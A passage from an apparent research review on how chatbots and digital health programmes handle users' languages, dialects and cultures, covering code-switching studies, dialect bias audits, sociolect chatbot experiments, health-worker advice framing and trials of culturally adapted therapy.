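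Two other features of the design make the results hard to interpret. People tend to answer in the language they are addressed in, so the English opening probably increased the share of English in both conversations. Everyone also discussed university first, so by the second conversation students had some experience of how the chatbot handled other languages. That could have encouraged them to switch even if the topic had stayed the same.

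A comparison group of 20 international students at an English-language medical school in Curaçao showed a similar pattern. English fell from 99% of their messages about university to 87% of those about culture, and Urdu, Punjabi and Spanish were among the languages that replaced it. The drop was statistically significant and suggests that the pattern isn't specific to the islands, but this group also discussed university first.

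Students changed language between messages much more often than within one. Only 2% to 3% of messages contained more than one language, and most of those paired English with Dutch or Papiamentu/o. The chatbot didn't always reply in the student's language, despite its instructions. One student wrote in Papiamentu about liking hot dogs and cheese pastries, and the chatbot replied in Spanish. The student answered in English, "Speak Papiamentu!" Another student wrote in Dutch and got a reply in mixed languages, then switched to English to say that the question made no sense. Both complaints count as English in the data, though neither shows a preference for English.

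In the survey, two-thirds of the students preferred to use English with AI, but most preferred Papiamentu/o with family (74%) and friends (83%), and Dutch at university (60%).

Students who described themselves as more familiar with AI switched languages less. Each extra point on a five-point familiarity scale was associated with about 1.3 fewer switches over the two conversations (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 2.3). Bush and colleagues suggest that frequent users may have learned that English gets better results. Alternatively, students who already did most of their work in English may have had more reason to use AI. The analysis, which was unplanned and covered only 35 students, can't distinguish between these explanations.

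The researchers also expected students to feel less comfortable switching languages with a chatbot than with a person, but they found no evidence of this. The two survey questions on comfort were worded as opposites, yet answers to one were almost unrelated to answers to the other, so they didn't measure comfort well. The sample may also be unusual, since only 42 of the 64 people who began the study finished it. Those who left may have included people who found the chatbot's Papiamentu/o frustrating.

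### Surveys and logs from other places

Ivanova, Fedorova and Artemova surveyed 301 writers from 49 countries in about January 2025 for *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* (2025). Nearly half of the multilingual respondents used AI only in English. Of those, 60% had never tried another language, so bad answers in their own language can't be why they used only English. Some wrongly believed that chatbots didn't support Swahili, Turkish or Bulgarian. A better model would make no difference to these writers unless someone told them about it.

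Ivanova and colleagues asked 36 freelancers to write an advertisement for a local event with a chatbot's help. The freelancers write training data and other texts for a platform called Toloka, usually in English. This task called for another language, and only 10 of them started in English. Some of their corrections were small but important. One writer changed a Swahili phrase whose literal meaning made no sense in context, and another fixed a mistake about Ramadan food customs.

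Chat logs from Australia seem to show the opposite. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) analysed 37,845 conversations from April 2023 to July 2025. Only 60.7% were in English, although English dominates the country's institutions. The researchers detected 65 languages, and the most common after English were Persian (11.3%), Chinese (5.7%) and Russian (4.8%).

The two results are compatible. The survey counted people who never use another language, and the logs counted conversations, so a minority of heavy users could account for much of the other 39%. The logs come from WildChat, a project that gave people free access to chatbots in exchange for permission to publish their conversations. Ma and colleagues warn that its users may not be typical. Persian's share of the conversations is far higher than Persian speakers' share of the Australian population. OpenAI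 didn't offer ChatGPT in Iran, China or Russia during this period, so some of these users may have been abroad and connecting through Australian servers.

The logs show that many people will use languages other than English when a chatbot accepts them, but not whether the answers were good. Translation was the most common specific task, at 9% of conversations, and the language of a translation request may depend more on the text than on the user's preference.

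*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) compared the share of users in each country who mainly used English with estimates of the share of the population who knew it. The share of users was generally lower in Europe and the Americas and higher in Africa, Asia and Oceania. The higher shares could mean that people there use English despite preferring another language, but early users of AI are also likely to be better educated than other people in their countries and to know more English. The estimates of English knowledge are also rough.

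### Varieties within a language

People can face the same pressure within a single language. In 2024, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tested ChatGPT on ten varieties of English. Smith, Fleisig and colleagues (2024) report in *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* that its replies contained 22% fewer distinctive features of standard American English than the users' messages did, and 28% fewer of standard British English. The reduction was more than 84% for each of the other eight varieties, including more than 96% for African American, Jamaican, Scottish and Singaporean English.

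Burke (2025), in *AI chatbots are 'alarmingly' biased against dialect speakers*, also reports that replies to the other varieties were 18% worse for stereotyping, 25% worse for demeaning content and 15% worse for condescension than replies to American or British English. These figures describe versions of ChatGPT from 2024 or earlier, so they may not apply to current models.

A later German audit suggests that the problem outlasted those versions. Researchers gave ten models, including GPT-5 mini from 2025 and Llama 3.1 from 2024, texts in standard German and in seven dialects, such as Bavarian and Kölsch. They asked the models to describe the writers and to match them with jobs and homes. Burke reports that the models portrayed dialect speakers as uneducated farm workers who needed anger management. The bias grew when the researchers told the models that a text was in dialect. A developer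 who labels a user "Bavarian speaker" to tailor a model's replies could therefore make the stereotyping worse.

In *Cultural Identity and Technological Representation in Nigerian News Casting*, Agbeleoba tested GPT-4, a model from 2023, on four news texts, each in a standard English version and a Nigerian English one. GPT-4 rated the Nigerian versions as less professional, described local features as informal or wrong, and removed them when it rewrote the texts, even though educated Nigerians and national newsreaders use this English at work. With only four texts and an old model, the study can't show how common the problem is now, but it shows what a Nigerian editor should check before using AI to polish scripts.

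Smith and colleagues use the term "standard AI-generated language ideology" for the broader pattern in which AI output defaults to standard American English and so reinforces the belief that it is the most appropriate way to write. They also describe "digital code switching", in which people drop their own language variety to get better service. Their paper makes an argument and doesn't measure how often this happens.

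Having the system imitate the user's variety has drawbacks. When ChatGPT did this in the Berkeley audit, native speakers rated the results as more demeaning than its replies to standard English. Imitation can also become caricature, or help outsiders pass as members of a community. But refusing to write in a variety at all would disappoint speakers who want it.

Understanding a language variety is less controversial than imitating it. In July 2025, a radio presenter tested Derby City Council's AI assistant by speaking to it in the local dialect, and the assistant struggled with words such as "mardy" (complaining) and "duck" (a term of affection). Residents who call about their bins need it to understand these words, whether or not it uses them. Experiments with users can test how people react to a system that speaks their sociolect.

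Adding more dialect data may also standardise a language. In an interview for BehanBox's *The Biases And Blinkers Of Big Tech's Language Models*, the Bhutanese technologist Leki Choden worries that developers will reduce a language with many local forms to one official digital version. Young people may then start to speak in the way machines understand. This is a prediction, but a benchmark in the official version would not detect this risk.

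### Preference or adjustment

People can have good reasons to use English with a chatbot, so English use isn't by itself evidence that the chatbot serves them poorly in their own language. In *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), a survey in Italy, 95% of users wrote to chatbots in Italian and 52% also used English. Many used English for work and Italian for personal matters. Others chose the language they needed the output in, looked for technical information that was easier to find in English, or wanted to practise. Someone writing to a foreign client, for example, might need English even if the model's Italian were excellent.

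Education also affects which language people use. Schools in Aruba teach in Dutch, with Papiamento only as a subject, so some students may speak Papiamento all day but find it harder to write. They would then be more likely to use Dutch or English in a typed chat, even if the model were equally good in all four languages. One of the freelance writers hadn't spoken their first language since leaving their village, because they had met nobody else who spoke it.

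But preference isn't the only reason people use English. The Mongolian students said they switched to it because of the answers, and some of the Italians who used English also thought its answers were more reliable. Using English can be sensible for these users even when the reason is a fault in the system.

Separating adjustment to poor service from other reasons for using English would take an experiment that changes the quality of service. Researchers could randomly give half the participants the existing chatbot and the other half a version whose Papiamentu/o answers are as good as its English ones, and tell everyone which languages they can use. Suppose 67% of people mainly used English with the existing version and 45% with the improved one. The difference of 22 percentage points would reflect adjustment to poor service, and the remaining 45% would reflect preference, habit or the nature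 of the task. The experiment should last for weeks, because people who have learned to use English with the chatbot may need time to try another language.

Experiments should also randomize the opening language, which Bush and colleagues call the most important follow-up to their study. Where an experiment isn't possible, researchers could use logs that follow the same users over time. If people abandon a language more often after a bad answer than after a good one, they are probably adjusting. Researchers would also need to find people who stopped using the system or never started, since those who can't write English have no dominant-language conversation to record.

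### Measures that would expose symbolic support

A count of supported languages, or of messages in each language, can't reveal whether support is symbolic. The measures below could.

| What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Task success by the user's preferred language | Speakers of one language finish fewer tasks or need more attempts |
| Reply language after every change of language | The system keeps the old language or picks a third one |
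| Retreat to the dominant language | People begin in their own language and finish in English |
| Whether advice applies where the user lives | The answer describes another country's laws or services |
| Language of search results, error messages and staff replies | Only the menu and greeting are in the user's language |
| Awareness of supported languages | People avoid a language because they think it won't work |

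Researchers measuring task success should ask people at the start which language they prefer and count everyone under that language, including those who switch or leave. If 100 people prefer Papiamentu/o, for example, 60 might get a poor first answer and switch to English, while 36 of the other 40 complete their task. Counting only the conversations that stayed in Papiamentu/o gives a success rate of 90%, although only 36 of the 100 people got what they needed in the language they wanted.

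Tests of which language a system replies in should include language switches in both directions, more than two languages and at least one low-resource language, as Bush and colleagues recommend. They should also include requests where the instruction and the text are in different languages. A system that copies the language of the last message would fail on these requests. One that mixes languages at random may annoy people, since users in *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* (2025) enjoyed only predictable mixing.

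The best reply language can also depend on how well someone knows each language. *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?* (2026) tests whether models can work this out from scripted conversations in which a person mentions, for example, which messages they find easy or tiring to read. A real system could often just ask, though it should still let people change their minds.

The clinic could run a short version of these tests before it adds Kurdish to the menu. A Kurdish-speaking tester would greet the chatbot in Turkish, describe chest pain in Kurdish and then ask in Turkish where to go. A second tester would have the same conversation entirely in Turkish. A doctor who reads both languages could check whether both testers got equally good advice, and whether the chatbot gave the first tester the warning to seek urgent care in Kurdish.

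## Experiments with people using culturally adapted systems

A tester can check whether a chatbot gives the same warning in Kurdish as in Turkish, but not whether patients will act on it. To find out how people respond, researchers give them different versions of a system and compare their ratings, choices and performance. Most of these experiments keep the information the same and change how the system speaks or whom it seems to represent, so they mainly test surface adaptation.

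### Early virtual characters

Researchers were building on-screen characters of different ethnicities in the early 2000s. Cassell (2009), in *Social Practice*, criticised most of that work for changing little beyond skin colour, hair and clothes. In one experiment Cassell discusses, college students preferred a virtual maths tutor of their own race and gender but learned most from the white male tutor. Cassell thinks the drawings may explain this, because the white man and the black woman looked professional, while the black man looked like a "homeboy" and the white woman looked ditsy.

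Cassell's team instead began by studying how children talk, observing 44 children aged 8 to 10 in the Chicago area, 24 of them African American. Pairs of children built a toy bridge together and then took turns playing teacher and student to practise explaining it. Twenty-two of the African American children had spoken only African American English (also called African American Vernacular English) wherever the team had observed them, and their teachers thought they couldn't learn standard English. Speakers of the dialect used about nine of its features per hundred words while building, but only four while playing teacher and student. They were adjusting their speech to the situation, which a system that always used dialect with them would not do.

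The team then built Alex, a life-size cartoon child that works on science tasks with a real child. They gave Alex an ambiguous race and gender so that children would judge the character by its speech and behaviour. One version of Alex used African American English during play and standard American English when practising a presentation (Finkelstein, Ogan and colleagues, 2015, *Alex*). The children also shifted towards standard English for the presentation, more than they had with human partners.

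Using the dialect also seemed to help children learn. According to the *Alex* project page on Justine Cassell's website, African American children reasoned better aloud about science after hearing an example in African American English than after hearing the same content in standard English. The lab couldn't tell whether this was because the dialect was easier to process or because it made the children feel closer to Alex. BOLD, a website about learning and development, reports that children who worked with the dialect-speaking character ended the study with better attitudes to their own dialect than those whose character spoke standard English.

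*The Impact of Linguistic and Cultural Congruity on Persuasion by Conversational Agents* (Yin, Bickmore and Cortés, 2010) tested whether a character from the user's own culture is more persuasive. The 43 participants were fluent in English and Spanish, and about two-thirds were Latino and the rest Anglo-American. Each person discussed exercise with one of two animated women, in English or Spanish. Katherine, the Anglo-American character, suggested getting off the bus a stop early. Catalina, the Latina character, talked about her parents and sister and suggested exercising with family or friends. Participants ranked ten statements about exercise by importance before and after the conversation, and the researchers used the change to measure persuasion.

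The effect of a cultural match depended on personality. People who don't much enjoy effortful thinking (in psychology, a low "need for cognition") trusted the character from their own culture more and changed their rankings more after talking to her. People who do enjoy it changed their rankings more after talking to the character from the other culture. The choice of language had no effect on persuasion, perhaps because everyone spoke both languages well.

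Dividing 43 people by cultural match, language and personality leaves about five in each group, so this result is only suggestive. The characters also differed in both advice and looks, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. One Spanish-speaking participant found Catalina, a character designed to be Latina, "very Caribbean" and said that their own people were more reserved.

### Chatbots that use a sociolect

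Language models have made it easy to build systems that use a sociolect, the language variety of a social group. *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues, 2025) tested whether using a sociolect makes adults rely on a chatbot more. The participants were 498 Black American speakers of African American English and 487 LGBTQ+ speakers of Queer slang, all in the United States.

Participants watched two short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. A chatbot offered suggestions in standard American English for one video and in the participant's sociolect for the other. For each question, participants chose whether to use the chatbot's response or work out the answer themselves. The researchers measured reliance as the share of questions on which people chose the chatbot.

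The chatbot was simulated. Its suggestions combined a friendly opening with a moderately confident phrase such as "I would say it's", but left out the answer so that people would react to the wording. GPT-4 wrote the sociolect versions, and the researchers kept phrases that at least four out of five reviewers recognised as the intended sociolect.

The table shows the differences between the two versions in standard deviations, a scale on which 0.2 is usually considered small.

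| Measure | African American English speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Higher with standard English (0.12) | No significant difference |
| Trust | Higher with standard English (0.19) | No significant difference |
| Satisfaction | Higher with standard English (0.20) | No significant difference |
| Frustration | Lower with standard English (0.21) | Lower with standard English (0.25) |
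| Social presence (a sense of connection with the system) | No significant difference | Higher with Queer slang (0.23) |
| Choice between the two | Standard English (0.44) | No significant difference |

The researchers predicted that people would rely more on the sociolect version and feel more positive about it. Only the social presence result for Queer slang matched a prediction. According to the paper's abstract, both groups relied more on the standard English version, but the difference for Queer slang speakers could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.09).

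These results come from the roughly 400 people in each group who passed a check on whether they thought the chatbot had used the sociolect successfully. The check probably removed many of the people who found the imitation least convincing, so the full groups might have liked it even less.

In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) asked twelve university students who speak African American English in daily life to read sample conversations with chatbots in five roles, including healthcare, teaching and customer service. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 had rewritten the chatbots' lines in light, medium or heavy versions of the dialect.

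The standard English version got the best ratings for warmth, trustworthiness and ease of communication, followed closely by light dialect. Heavy dialect did worst. But the ratings depended a lot on whether the students had liked the idea of a dialect-speaking chatbot before they saw any examples, so the researchers suggest making dialect an option that users can turn on. The study had only 12 raters, who often disagreed, so it can't show how common each reaction is.

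### Being understood and being imitated

Many of the objections in Basoah and colleagues' experiment were to a machine imitating people. Some Black participants said the chatbot sounded unnatural or seemed to be mocking them. One was especially uncomfortable that the programmer might not be Black. Some Queer slang speakers found the slang exaggerated or wrong for the setting, and one said that nobody talks like that all the time.

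Other participants enjoyed the adapted language. One Black participant said the answers "felt more like me talking", and a Queer slang speaker liked being called "diva". The researchers found positive emotions in 32% of the comments about the Queer slang version. They suggest that Black participants were less positive partly because people often grow up speaking African American English with their families, whereas most people learn Queer slang later in life. Some participants also described African American English as improper, so part of the preference for standard English may reflect its prestige.

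These results don't show whether people want a system to understand their sociolect. Basoah and colleagues' participants read questions in standard English and clicked a button, so the chatbot had no user writing to interpret. In Finch and colleagues' sample conversations, the users wrote in standard English, but the chatbot replied in dialect. A person who replied to standard English in dialect might also seem to be putting on an act.

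Finch and colleagues asked whether the chatbot seemed likely to understand the reader, and the standard English version again scored best. Replying in dialect doesn't seem to convince people that a system understands the dialect. But real understanding does matter to them. In earlier research that Finch and colleagues cite, speakers of African American English saw chatbots as less accommodating because the chatbots couldn't understand or use the dialect well.

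Developers can build a system's ability to understand a dialect separately from its ability to speak it. Finkelstein and colleagues made a program that recognised African American English from the sound of a sentence, and tested it without connecting it to Alex. It was right 71.4% of the time on recordings by one professional actor, compared with 50% for guessing, so it was far from accurate enough to determine how Alex should speak to a child. A system with a better recogniser could use it only to understand people and always reply in standard English.

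An experiment could also separately test a system's abilities to understand a dialect and to reply in it. Participants would speak their own dialect to a system that understood it either well or badly and replied either in that dialect or in standard English. If good understanding helped regardless of how the system replied, developers could provide it to everyone and make replies in dialect optional.

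It isn't clear why children learned more from a dialect-speaking Alex when many adults disliked dialect-speaking chatbots. Alex's designers studied real children's speech and presented the character as another child, while the chatbots used an assistant's lines rewritten by a model. Finch and colleagues told the models to sound like a middle-aged African American woman, but raters noted that most sounded like a young man. The studies also measured different things. A child can learn from a character without liking it, and nobody measured whether the adults learned anything.

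### When mixing languages works

Imitation can help when it follows the way people really speak. *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* describes two experiments in which Spanish speakers in the United States and a GPT-4 chatbot took turns guiding each other along a route on a map. The researchers recruited about 50 people for each version of the chatbot.

In one experiment, software sometimes translated the chatbot's whole message into the other language. When it did so at random, people found communication harder, and average enjoyment was 70 out of 100, compared with 84 for the unaltered chatbot. None of the predictable patterns reduced enjoyment significantly, even when the chatbot always replied in the language the person hadn't just used, perhaps because people saw the switch as a courtesy.

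The other experiment put English nouns into Spanish sentences. Spanish uses "el" before masculine nouns, such as *tenedor* (fork), and "la" before feminine ones, such as *cuchara* (spoon). Many bilinguals say "el" before an English noun whatever the gender of its Spanish equivalent, so "el spoon" sounds normal to them but "la fork" sounds wrong.

| Chatbot's wording | Example | Enjoyment (0–100) |
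|---|---|---|
| Spanish only | la cuchara | 86.0 |
| English for feminine nouns, with "el" | el spoon | 84.1 |
| English for all nouns, keeping the Spanish gender | la spoon, el fork | 77.9 |
| English for masculine nouns, with "la" | la fork | 74.7 |

People enjoyed "el spoon" about as much as plain Spanish and found its instructions easier to understand. Their routes were also more accurate, with an average error of 2.2, compared with 3.1 for plain Spanish. "La fork" made the task less enjoyable and communication harder. The version that kept the Spanish gender also lowered enjoyment, even though it follows the textbook rule. However, it replaced more nouns than the others, so people may simply have disliked the amount of mixing.

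Even when the chatbot's code-switching was predictable, participants never enjoyed it significantly more than unaltered messages. The clearest benefit was better performance, which occurred only when the chatbot mixed the languages in a way that many bilinguals do.

### Framing advice for health workers in India

Designers can also make a system sound like a colleague or an official. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, tested this in rural Rajasthan with 61 community health workers known as ASHAs. These women support mothers and babies in their own communities, often with limited training and little supervision.

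The researchers made mock-ups of four WhatsApp chatbots in Hindi that gave the same information. Asked when to give a tuberculosis vaccine, the neutral version stated that it should be given at birth. Another reported that 84% of local ASHAs give it then. The narrative version attributed the advice to Radhika, an ASHA in the area, and the authority version cited Health Department guidelines.

Each worker compared the chatbots two at a time and chose the one she preferred. She then read four exchanges and said whether she would follow the advice in each. About half of the advice was wrong. Two of the questions were routine, and the other two involved a conflict between official guidance and local circumstances, such as a family refusing a hospital birth.

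The researchers defined calibrated trust as the percentage of correct advice that workers would follow minus the percentage of wrong advice they would follow. A perfect score is 100, and a score of 0 means that workers follow correct and wrong advice equally often. The counts below combine the routine and difficult questions and are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Framing | Workers who preferred it in its pairing | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Calibrated trust |
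|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 22 of 61 | 21 of 25 | 18 of 33 | 29 |
| What most local ASHAs do | 36 of 61 | 23 of 29 | 20 of 29 | 10 |
| A colleague's story | 53 of 61 | 24 of 28 | 34 of 36 | −9 |
| Health Department guidelines | 11 of 61 | 35 of 39 | 2 of 25 | 82 |

The workers liked the colleague's story best and would have followed its wrong advice in 34 of 36 cases. They liked the Health Department version least and would have followed its wrong advice in 2 of 25. The numbers are small, but a difference this large is hard to attribute to chance.

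Interviews suggest why the story was so popular. ASHAs often ask one another for help before they ask a supervisor. One stopped asking about her mistakes after her supervisor scolded her in front of 15 colleagues for recording 1,000 vaccine vials instead of 100. Another said she could ask the narrative chatbot about menstruation or family planning without feeling judged. These are real advantages because workers need to feel comfortable asking a chatbot questions to get help from it.

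The same familiarity made errors easier to accept. The narrative chatbot told one worker that a child who misses a measles and rubella vaccine at nine months shouldn't get it later. She had never heard this, but she assumed it was a new rule because a colleague had supposedly said so. Workers said the official tone instead made them slow down and compare the advice with their training.

Another possible explanation is that the workers had learned the official guidelines, so they could recognise a false claim about them. They couldn't check a story about what an unnamed colleague had done, and the story might even have been true. If so, an official voice would protect people who already know the rules but could mislead patients or new staff who don't. The experiment can't test this because all its questions came from the ASHAs' training material.

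The story was popular, but one new worker preferred the official version because she didn't yet know the other ASHAs in her area. Wadhwa and colleagues didn't design the framings with the workers, and note that caste, kinship or local history might also affect whose advice carries weight.

The researchers suggest using stories when someone is exploring a topic and guidelines when the person is about to act, or combining the two in one message. They haven't tested either idea. A combined message might keep the warmth of a story and the checking that official language seems to prompt, but it might also make a wrong answer more convincing. A real system would also need real stories. The researchers made up the colleagues' advice and told the workers so afterwards, but a chatbot in daily use would have no occasion to do that.

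### Therapy texts adapted by AI

*Cultural Relevance and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Techniques Adapted by AI* (Demetry, Carlbring and Andersson, 2026) tested whether AI could do the cultural adaptation itself. AI and a psychologist each translated two Swedish texts from online therapy programmes into Arabic and adapted them, following the same framework for matters such as language, metaphors and goals. One text teaches people to face situations that make them anxious, and the other teaches them to notice automatic thoughts. The psychologist, who has a Syrian background and lives in Sweden, took four and a half hours.

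The raters were 128 Arabic-speaking immigrants and refugees, nearly all living in Sweden, Denmark or Germany. Each rated two texts without knowing who or what had adapted them. The table shows average scores for cultural relevance, on a scale from 5 to 25.

| | AI | Psychologist | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First text read | 18.5 | 16.4 | Yes |
| Second text read | 18.2 | 17.9 | No |

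Ratings of acceptability, such as whether people liked the exercise and found it clear, didn't differ significantly for either text. The AI's lead on relevance with the first text came from higher ratings for familiar expressions, goals and concepts, while ratings for dialect and local wording didn't differ significantly. Since the lead disappeared with the second text, the safest reading is that the AI did about as well as this psychologist, though another psychologist might have done better or worse.

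The experiment doesn't show that adaptation improved the texts, because nobody rated a plain Arabic translation, which might also have scored 18. The raters also weren't patients, so their scores can't show whether the exercises would help someone with anxiety.

"Arabic-speaking" is a broad proxy for culture too. The largest groups of raters were born in Syria (30), Iraq (27) and Sweden (23), and about a third were children of immigrants or refugees. A text that felt familiar to a rater who grew up in Damascus might have felt foreign to one who grew up in Malmö, and an average score would hide that difference.

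### Why the measures disagree

Each of the main measures in these experiments can miss something important.

| Measure | What it captures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Which version people would rather use | Whether they notice its mistakes |
| Perceived relevance | Whether the content seems to fit their culture | Whether it is accurate or useful |
| Reliance | How often they act on the system's advice | Whether they should have |
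| Correct decisions | Whether they accept good advice and reject bad advice | Whether they would choose to use the system at all |

In Basoah and colleagues' experiment, people relied more on whichever version they preferred. That would be good if the preferred version gave accurate answers and dangerous if it didn't, but the experiment withheld the answers, so we can't tell which. Lower reliance on the African American English version could therefore have been a loss or a sensible precaution.

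Of the perceptions measured, satisfaction correlated most strongly with reliance, but the correlations were only 0.29 to 0.44. A satisfaction survey would therefore be a poor substitute for recording what people do. There was a similar gap in the code-switching experiment, where phrases like "el spoon" improved people's routes without making the task more enjoyable.

Two versions of a chatbot can lead to about the same share of correct decisions but different mistakes. Suppose a health chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and ASHAs follow its advice at the rates in Wadhwa and colleagues' experiment. They would decide correctly about 82% of the time with either the neutral version or the colleague's story. But they would follow about 27 wrong answers from the neutral version and 47 from the story. The totals are similar because they would also reject slightly less of the story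 version's correct advice.

Following wrong advice is the more serious of those errors because it may lead a worker to give a child the wrong dose. A worker who rejects correct advice can usually fall back on her training or ask a supervisor. With the Health Department version, workers would follow only about four of the 50 wrong answers, if they were willing to use it.

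## Trials and meta-analyses of outcomes

The community health workers in Rajasthan said which answers they would follow, but that experiment couldn't show whether the mothers and babies they visit would be healthier as a result. Outcome trials can show such effects because they track people for weeks or months. Most trials of cultural adaptation have tested human therapists, self-help books or apps with a fixed script, not AI. They are still the best evidence on whether adaptation helps people, although a chatbot that adjusts to each user might do better or worse.

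### The comparison that answers the question

A trial can isolate the effect of adaptation if one group gets the adapted system and another gets the same system without the adaptation. Researchers should assign people to groups at random, because people who seek out an adapted version may differ from those who don't. They should also measure an outcome that matters to users, such as depression, blood sugar or reading ability.

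Many trials compare an adapted programme with a waiting list rather than with the original programme, so they don't measure what the adaptation itself contributed. Suppose people on the waiting list improve by 2 points on a depression scale and people who get the adapted programme improve by 8. The programme helps, but the trial doesn't show how much people would have improved with the original version. If they would also have improved by 8 points, the adaptation added nothing. If they would have improved by 3, the adaptation accounts for most of the benefit, and if by 10, it made the programme less effective.

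Comparing an adapted programme in one population with the original in another doesn't show whether the adaptation helped. *Effect of Cultural Adaptation of a Smartphone-Based Self-Help Programme on Its Acceptability* (Heim, Burchert and colleagues, 2024) describes an online depression programme that had a medium-sized effect among Dutch users. When researchers adapted it for Turkish immigrants in the Netherlands, it did no better than the control condition, and 42% of participants dropped out, compared with 17% of the Dutch users. The adaptation may have failed, but the original, which nobody tested with Turkish immigrants, might have done even worse with them.

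### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis pools the results of many trials. Because trials use different scales, researchers first convert each result into an effect size, which is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals' scores vary).

Heim and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found an effect of 0.52 in trials that directly compared adapted and unadapted versions of the same treatment. An effect of this size means that the average person given the adapted version does better than about 70% of those given the unadapted version, compared with 50% if adaptation made no difference. This is a worthwhile gain, but it comes from a small number of studies.

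Other pooled figures come from many more studies but measure something different. *Assessing the efficacy of a culturally adapted cognitive behavioural internet-delivered treatment*, a plan for a trial, cites an effect of 0.67 from a meta-analysis of 136 studies and 0.45 from an older one of 76. The 0.67 combines comparisons with unadapted treatment and comparisons with waiting lists and other controls, so an unknown part of it is the benefit of getting treatment at all.

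The same problem affects a recent meta-analysis of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. *The Effectiveness and Outcomes of Culturally Adapted Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (Wakif, Ip and colleagues, 2026) pooled 16 trials with 4,787 participants. Some adaptations were substantial. For example, therapists treating Cambodian refugees focused on panic attacks that began with sensations in the neck or with standing up. The researchers excluded apps, websites and self-help, so the results are not direct evidence about AI.

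| Symptoms | Trials | Average reduction (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 10 | 0.86 | 0.07 to 1.66 |
| Depression | 14 | 0.59 | −0.04 to 1.23 |
| Post-traumatic stress | 8 | 0.66 | −0.61 to 1.94 |
| Stress or emotional distress | 5 | 1.49 | −0.15 to 3.13 |
| Physical symptoms | 3 | 0.89 | 0.16 to 1.61 |

Only the results for anxiety and physical symptoms were statistically significant. In their discussion, Wakif and colleagues list depression among the strongest and most consistent effects, but its interval includes zero, and the estimate fell to 0.34 when they adjusted for studies that may have gone unpublished. Results also varied so much between trials that the researchers treat the averages as descriptions of a mixed set of results. They excluded 21 of the 37 eligible trials because of incomplete statistics.

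Seven of the 16 trials compared adapted CBT with usual care, five with a waiting list, and four with another treatment or activity, such as muscle relaxation. Only one trial, with Chinese Americans, compared it with standard CBT. The pooled effects are therefore mostly evidence for therapy in general rather than for cultural adaptation.

Direct comparisons are just as scarce for digital programmes. *Cultural adaptation of internet- and mobile-based interventions for mental disorders* (Spanhel, Balci and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 55 articles on adapted online programmes and found none that compared an adapted programme with the original.

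*Culturally adapting internet- and mobile-based health promotion interventions* (Balci, Spanhel and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 13 trials, with 10,747 participants, of programmes for exercise, diet, smoking, drinking and sexual health. Compared with active controls, culturally adapted programmes had effects of 0.10 in the short term and 0.20 in the long term, neither of which was statistically significant. The three trials of exercise programmes showed a larger long-term effect of 0.48. Balci and colleagues conclude that adapting such programmes "might not be worth the effort".

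That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the active controls weren't unadapted versions of the same programmes. One control group got a fitness tracker, another text messages about unrelated health topics, and another one text a week about smoking. *Challenges in implementing cultural adaptations of digital health interventions* repeats the mistake when it reports that adapted tools were no better than "non-adapted ones". Nine of the 13 trials also made only surface changes, so the review is weak evidence about deep adaptation.

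Another approach is to test whether programmes with more adaptation have larger effects. In *Cultural Adaptation of Minimally Guided Interventions for Common Mental Disorders*, Harper Shehadeh, Heim and colleagues (2016) scored eight trials of self-help books and online programmes on how many of eight elements, such as language, metaphors and goals, the designers had adapted. Each additional adapted element was associated with an effect size about 0.12 larger. But the trials also differed in the type of therapy, its length and the amount of human support, any of which could explain the pattern, and eight trials are too few to separate these influences reliably.

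### Trials of the same treatment with and without adaptation

In *Feasibility and Acceptability of Online Culturally Adapted Cognitive Behavioural Therapy*, Naeem, Husain and colleagues (2025) tested cultural adaptation directly by randomly assigning 146 Canadians of South Asian origin with depression or anxiety to adapted or standard CBT. Human therapists delivered both by video, in English. The researchers based the adapted version on interviews with patients, relatives, professionals and community leaders.

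| Average score | Adapted CBT | Standard CBT |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the service | 140.8 | 126.7 |
| Client's rating of the working relationship | 219.7 | 208.2 |
| Depression before therapy (0–21) | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| Depression at 12 weeks | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Depression at 36 weeks | 5.9 | 6.2 |

People who received the adapted therapy were more satisfied and had better working relationships with their therapists, and both differences were statistically significant. Depression improved by similar amounts in both groups, with no statistically significant difference. The adaptation itself may not explain the higher satisfaction, because each version had only three therapists, and those who delivered the adapted one got extra training and supervision in cultural sensitivity.

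Naeem and colleagues conclude that adapted CBT is "as effective as" standard CBT, but their trial can't show this. They chose the number of participants to detect an effect of 0.68, which is larger than the pooled effect of 0.52 from direct comparisons. Under their assumptions, an effect of 0.52 would be a difference of about 1.8 points on this scale. At 12 weeks, the confidence interval for the difference ran from about half a point in favour of the adapted version to nearly two points in favour of the standard one. A large benefit from adaptation is therefore unlikely, but the trial does not rule out a small benefit or some harm.

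Other small trials found little difference in outcomes. *Cultural adaptations to augment health and mental health services*, a systematic review, lists one in which 35 Latino teenagers got standard or adapted CBT for drug use. Parents in the adapted group were more satisfied, but the teenagers' drug use didn't differ significantly between the groups. Adaptation also didn't significantly improve blood pressure in a walking programme for 128 Chinese Americans, or weight loss in a faith-based programme for 59 African American women. Trials this small can easily miss a modest benefit.

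### Surface against deep adaptation for Albanian speakers

Heim and colleagues ran a rare trial that compared surface and deep adaptation of Step-by-Step, a digital self-help programme for depression. The World Health Organization developed the programme with partners in Lebanon, Germany and Switzerland. In its five sessions, an illustrated character tells the story of his recovery and a cartoon doctor explains exercises such as managing stress and planning activities. The app follows a script and doesn't use AI.

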